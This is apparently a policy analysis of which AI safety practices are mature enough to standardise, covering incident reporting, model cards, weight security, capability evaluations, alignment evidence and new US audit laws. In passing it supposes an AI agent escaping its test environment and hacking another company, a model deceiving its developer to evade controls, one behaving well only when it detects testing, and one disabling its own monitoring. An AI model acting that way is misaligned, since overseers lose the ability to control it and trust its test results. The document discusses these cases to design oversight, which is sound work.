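The topics in the top class are less ready than its name suggests. NIST considered whether people clearly need a standard, whether international involvement would improve it, whether speed matters, and whether the science exists. Only the last is about readiness. A topic could also join the top class if only part of it was ready. NIST included measurement, for example, but thought that red-teaming and measuring how well safeguards work might need more research first. It also wanted more work on how organisations should decide which risks to accept, a judgement that the EU's draft on risk management leaves to the company.

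NIST warned that a standard issued before the science supports it could be "counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". It didn't rank most safety practices individually, so the table below rates five of them against the four conditions. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Practice | Agreed terms | Repeatable measurement | Evidence of less harm | Outside check | What a standard could cover now |
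|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Partly | Partly | Little | Partly | A common format |
| Documentation of models and data | Mostly | Partly | Little | Partly | A template |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Partly | Some, from ordinary cybersecurity | Yes | Specific protections |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Partly | Often not | Little | Partly | How to report a test |
| Evidence of alignment | No | No | No | No | Which records to keep |

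### Incident reports

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes some incident reports compulsory from January 2027. Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations will have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the state House passed the bill by 110 votes to none.

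The Illinois definition is narrower than the definition of a control incident that NIST and the security agencies published in October 2026. If an agent escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, that would be a control incident. Under the Illinois definition, it would probably count only if the agent had deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. The other three Illinois categories all involve death, injury or damage on a huge scale.

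A common format could work for governments that define incidents differently if it recorded each fact separately. Developers could report what the system did, whether anyone was harmed and whether the event was a near-miss, and each government could then decide which reports it wanted. The Illinois Act requires developers to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. That is enough to alert an official, but probably not enough to find a common cause across a hundred incidents.

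Regulators can easily check whether an incident report is complete, but they can't see incidents that nobody reports. Illinois tries to reduce this problem by accepting reports from the public and protecting whistleblowers. There is little evidence yet that AI incident reports prevent harm, although NIST thinks experience from cybersecurity and healthcare could help.

### Documentation of models and data

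Developers already publish "model cards", which describe a model's intended uses, limitations and test results. Researchers have studied model cards and similar documents for datasets, so NIST considers them a good basis for a standard. NIST is less sure how companies that use a model should send its developer information, such as security weaknesses they find.

Under the Illinois Act, a developer must publish a new model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must also publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments. Officials could use these to compare many models quickly, but only if developers use the same headings and mean the same things by them. A standard would set the headings and define them.

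A template seems ready to standardise, as long as nobody treats a completed one as proof that the model is safe. It is much easier to check that a template is complete than that it is accurate, and a company can fill in every box and still describe its training data misleadingly. The Act partly deals with this by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk and giving auditors access to unredacted documents.

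### Security of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Preventing theft is mostly ordinary computer security, such as limiting who can copy the weights, recording every attempt and watching for unusual transfers. An auditor can check all of these measures. Testers can also try to steal the weights, but a more skilled attacker might succeed where they fail.

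This practice comes closest to passing the whole test. The main unsettled question is how much security to require. Stopping a dishonest employee is much easier than stopping a foreign intelligence service, and stronger protection may slow a company's researchers. A standard could define several security levels according to the attacker each should stop, and a government could then decide which level a given model needs.

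The Illinois Act will require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff, but it sets no minimum level of protection. Developers have to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to injury, death or enormous damage, and by then it may be too late to do much about the theft.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

These tests check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a weapon or break into a power company's network. Evidence from 2026 shows how unreliable tests of AI models can be. The three examples below involve tests of general ability, but tests for dangerous abilities use many of the same methods.

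SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was one of the main measures of how well models write code. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). That is at least 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Nobody could simply adjust the scores, because the faulty checks lowered them while the exposure in training raised them.

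Results can also depend on the software around a model. In September the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). If a test for hacking ability varied this much, a developer could get a model's score below a danger threshold just by choosing different software.

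Some tests also become unreliable as models become more capable. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR said that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours, so the measurement became unreliable for the most capable models, which are the ones a safety standard most needs to cover.

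All this makes it too early for an international standard with a pass mark. A standard for reporting tests is more realistic, and could require testers to record the exact version of the model, the tools it had, the number of attempts and how they checked the questions for mistakes. NIST also thinks there is enough research to standardise some general methods, such as showing that a test measures what it is supposed to. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which Kelley described, could keep test questions out of models' training data if the agency keeps its data private.

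### Evidence that a model is aligned

An aligned model tries to do what its developers intend, even when nobody is watching. Developers can count how often a model lies or disobeys in a test. But a model that recognises the test might behave well only because it is being tested, and it would then score the same as an aligned model. More tests of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because the model might recognise those too.

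Researchers may eventually be able to tell the difference by examining how a model reaches its decisions. NIST puts methods for explaining those decisions in its least mature class and doesn't mention alignment in its ranking. A certificate of alignment would therefore be worth very little now.

Reporting of clear failures is easier to standardise, because a developer that catches a model disabling its own monitoring can report it without settling what alignment means. A standard could also list which records to keep, such as logs and copies of the model, so that researchers can re-examine them when they have better methods.

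### Auditors need something to audit against

Legislators have started to require audits without waiting for standards. From 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. It is the first state to do this, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Each of these developers must publish a safety framework, and the auditor will check whether the developer has followed it. The framework has to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, but the Act doesn't name any. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which mostly cover collecting evidence and staying independent, and don't specify how much testing a dangerous model needs. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass, but it would have to publish the framework and a redacted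 copy of the audit, so outsiders could at least criticise them.

Federal guidance could fill part of this gap. The Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that Illinois has approved as equivalent. A developer that chooses this route and then doesn't follow the document breaks state law, even if the guidance was originally voluntary. NIST's October practices probably don't qualify, because an approved document must require independent audits.

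California has started with the auditors. In September 2026 the governor signed SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. The standards in AB 1405 cover auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to MLex (2026), so auditors can't use them to judge whether a model is safe. A March version of the bill also required auditors to follow industry standards, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, but the final law may differ. The June version gave the state until 1 January 2029 to set up the register, according to CalMatters. If the final law kept that date, Illinois could need auditors a year before California's register opens.

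The White House accord has the tightest timetable. Its signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, a month before their minimum internal standards are due, so some auditors may start work before the company that hired them has decided what they should check.

More audit laws may be coming. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would license organisations to audit the largest developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar system.

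According to Tech Jack Solutions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, says the Illinois audits have no standard method, no qualified profession to carry them out and no agreed rules on evidence. The association has an interest in avoiding audits, but its objection has merit. NIST put conformity assessment in its second class partly because assessors need a standard to check against.

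Early audits could still help produce the standards. Auditors in Illinois have to describe their methods in their reports. After a year or two, a standards body could compare those methods and see which ones found real problems.

### The case for starting early

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung argued for early standards in an online essay written while NIST was still developing its AI risk framework. They argue that governments often look to existing standards for safety rules, so legislators may overlook good AI safety practices that have not been standardised by the time they want to act. The Illinois Act supports this argument, since it requires developers to explain how they use standards, though few exist yet.

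They also think standards can help without a law. A company that ignores a recognised practice has to explain why, and a smaller developer can adopt the practice instead of inventing its own. US law also gives companies that take part in genuine standards work some protection from competition lawsuits, which makes it less risky for rival AI companies to cooperate on safety.

A new standards body would take several years to build, so O'Keefe and colleagues want people to start before all the technical questions are answered. Their ideal body would concentrate on the most powerful AI, publish its standards for free and update them quickly. The EU's experience suggests it would take that long, since many experts on its AI committee had never drafted a standard before.

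However, this is a better argument for preparing early than for publishing requirements early. Researchers can agree on terms, train people and compare test methods before a standard sets any requirements. A comment under the essay, apparently by Cihon, suggests regularly asking experts how mature each practice is and which should be standardised first, as an easy way to decide when a practice is ready.

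The comment also points out that standards usually spread good practice from the leading companies to everyone else, but don't easily influence the leaders themselves. This is a serious limitation for advanced AI, because the leading companies build the most dangerous models. Securing model weights may be an exception, because even a leading AI company can learn about security from banks and the military.

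### What could go wrong

An early standard could make a weak practice hard to replace, because companies build their procedures around it, auditors learn to check it, and both then have a reason to resist changing it. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour et al., 2023) describes workshops on what AI could learn from standards in five other fields. One example was US workplace safety, where a new binding rule can take 10 to 12 years. If a regulator that slow made today's AI tests compulsory, companies could still have to run them long after the tests had stopped working.

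A committee can reduce this risk by publishing a technical report, which describes what people know without setting requirements, or a technical specification, as ISO has done for AI testing. It can also give a standard an expiry date, so that it lapses unless the committee renews it. Expiry dates suit capability tests, which go out of date quickly. They suit weight security less well, because old rules on who may copy the weights are usually better than none.

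Guidance with numbered versions is easier to update, but a law that refers to it has the same problem as a standard that cites an outside test. A reference to a fixed version goes out of date, while a reference to the newest version lets whoever writes the guidance change companies' legal duties. A reasonable compromise is for a regulator to approve each new version after a short comment period.

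False assurance is harder to prevent. A customer who sees a certificate may assume that the product is safe, even if the auditor checked only the company's paperwork. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that standards bodies should state how much a standard reduces the worst risks, and that companies shouldn't be allowed to conclude that a system is safe just because it meets a list of requirements. This is good advice, but for most AI practices nobody has the evidence to estimate this reduction. Auditors could at least list what they didn't test on the front page of the certificate.

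The largest firms may also write the rules to suit themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that company employees have a lot of influence in standards bodies. A large developer might propose the tests it already runs, which would cost it nothing but could miss its weaknesses. Smaller firms would then have to pay to copy its methods. Narayanan and colleagues recommend a government office to help small businesses comply and funds to help people access standards.

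The Illinois audits apply only to very large developers, so the cost to small firms isn't a problem. But those developers have much of the expertise a standards committee would need. Help for small businesses won't reduce the committee's reliance on them, so independent researchers need the money and access to check what the developers propose.

### How to find out whether a standard works

Supporters and critics of early standards both lack evidence about results. Lane, a professor emerita at New York University, found very little research on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals. In 2026 she proposed evaluating standards with methods economists already apply to policies such as job training and anti-poverty programmes. Nobody has yet applied her proposal to an AI standard.

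An evaluation would begin with a "theory of change", a written explanation of how the standard should lead to a benefit. For an incident-report format, the explanation might be that experts write the format, companies adopt it, they learn about each other's failures sooner, they fix their own systems faster, and fewer people suffer harm. The evaluator collects data on each step. If the number of accidents doesn't fall, the evaluator may be able to tell whether companies never adopted the format or adopted it and learned nothing.

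The evaluator also needs to estimate what would have happened without the standard. Careful companies are more likely to adopt it, so simply comparing companies that adopt it with those that don't would be misleading. Lane suggests comparing how much each group changes, a method called difference in differences.

Suppose some companies start using a common incident-report format and others don't. The evaluator shouldn't judge the format by the number of incidents reported, because a good format might encourage companies to report more of them. A better measure is how many days a company takes to fix a weakness after another company first reports it. All the numbers in this example are invented:

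| | Average in the year before | Average in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 40 days | 22 days | −18 days |
| Non-adopters | 44 days | 34 days | −10 days |

Looking only at the adopters suggests that the format saved 18 days. Comparing the two groups in the second year suggests 12. But the non-adopters also improved by 10 days, perhaps because everyone had better security tools, so the estimate is:

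$$(22 - 40) - (34 - 44) = -18 + 10 = -8$$

The format appears to have saved eight days. That estimate is correct only if the adopters would otherwise have improved by the same 10 days as the non-adopters. The evaluator can look for evidence against this assumption in earlier years. If the adopters had already been improving by five days a year more than the non-adopters, and would have continued to do so, the format saved only three days.

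Non-adopters might also read the adopters' reports and fix their own systems sooner, which would narrow the gap between the groups and make the format look less useful than it was. Comparing five leading AI developers with five others would also involve too few companies to rule out chance. A study of the hundreds of businesses that use AI agents would be better, although the results might not apply to the developers.

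Random selection would give a more reliable answer. If 400 businesses wanted free help with the format and a government chose 200 of them by lottery, the businesses that got help would probably be similar at the start to those that didn't. The evaluator could then compare the two groups with less concern about which companies had volunteered. Lane warns that randomised trials can be very expensive, but this one could use records that many companies already keep.

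Faster repairs wouldn't prove that the format had prevented harm. Serious accidents are rare, so showing a reduction might take many years. Lane notes that investments in agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off, and evaluators often have to rely on earlier signs.

Lane recommends collecting data before a standard comes out, because companies may not be able to reconstruct old records afterwards. ISO/IEC 25870, the international format for reporting AI incidents, was still a draft in March 2026, so an evaluator who started before its publication could measure how quickly companies fix weaknesses without the standard.
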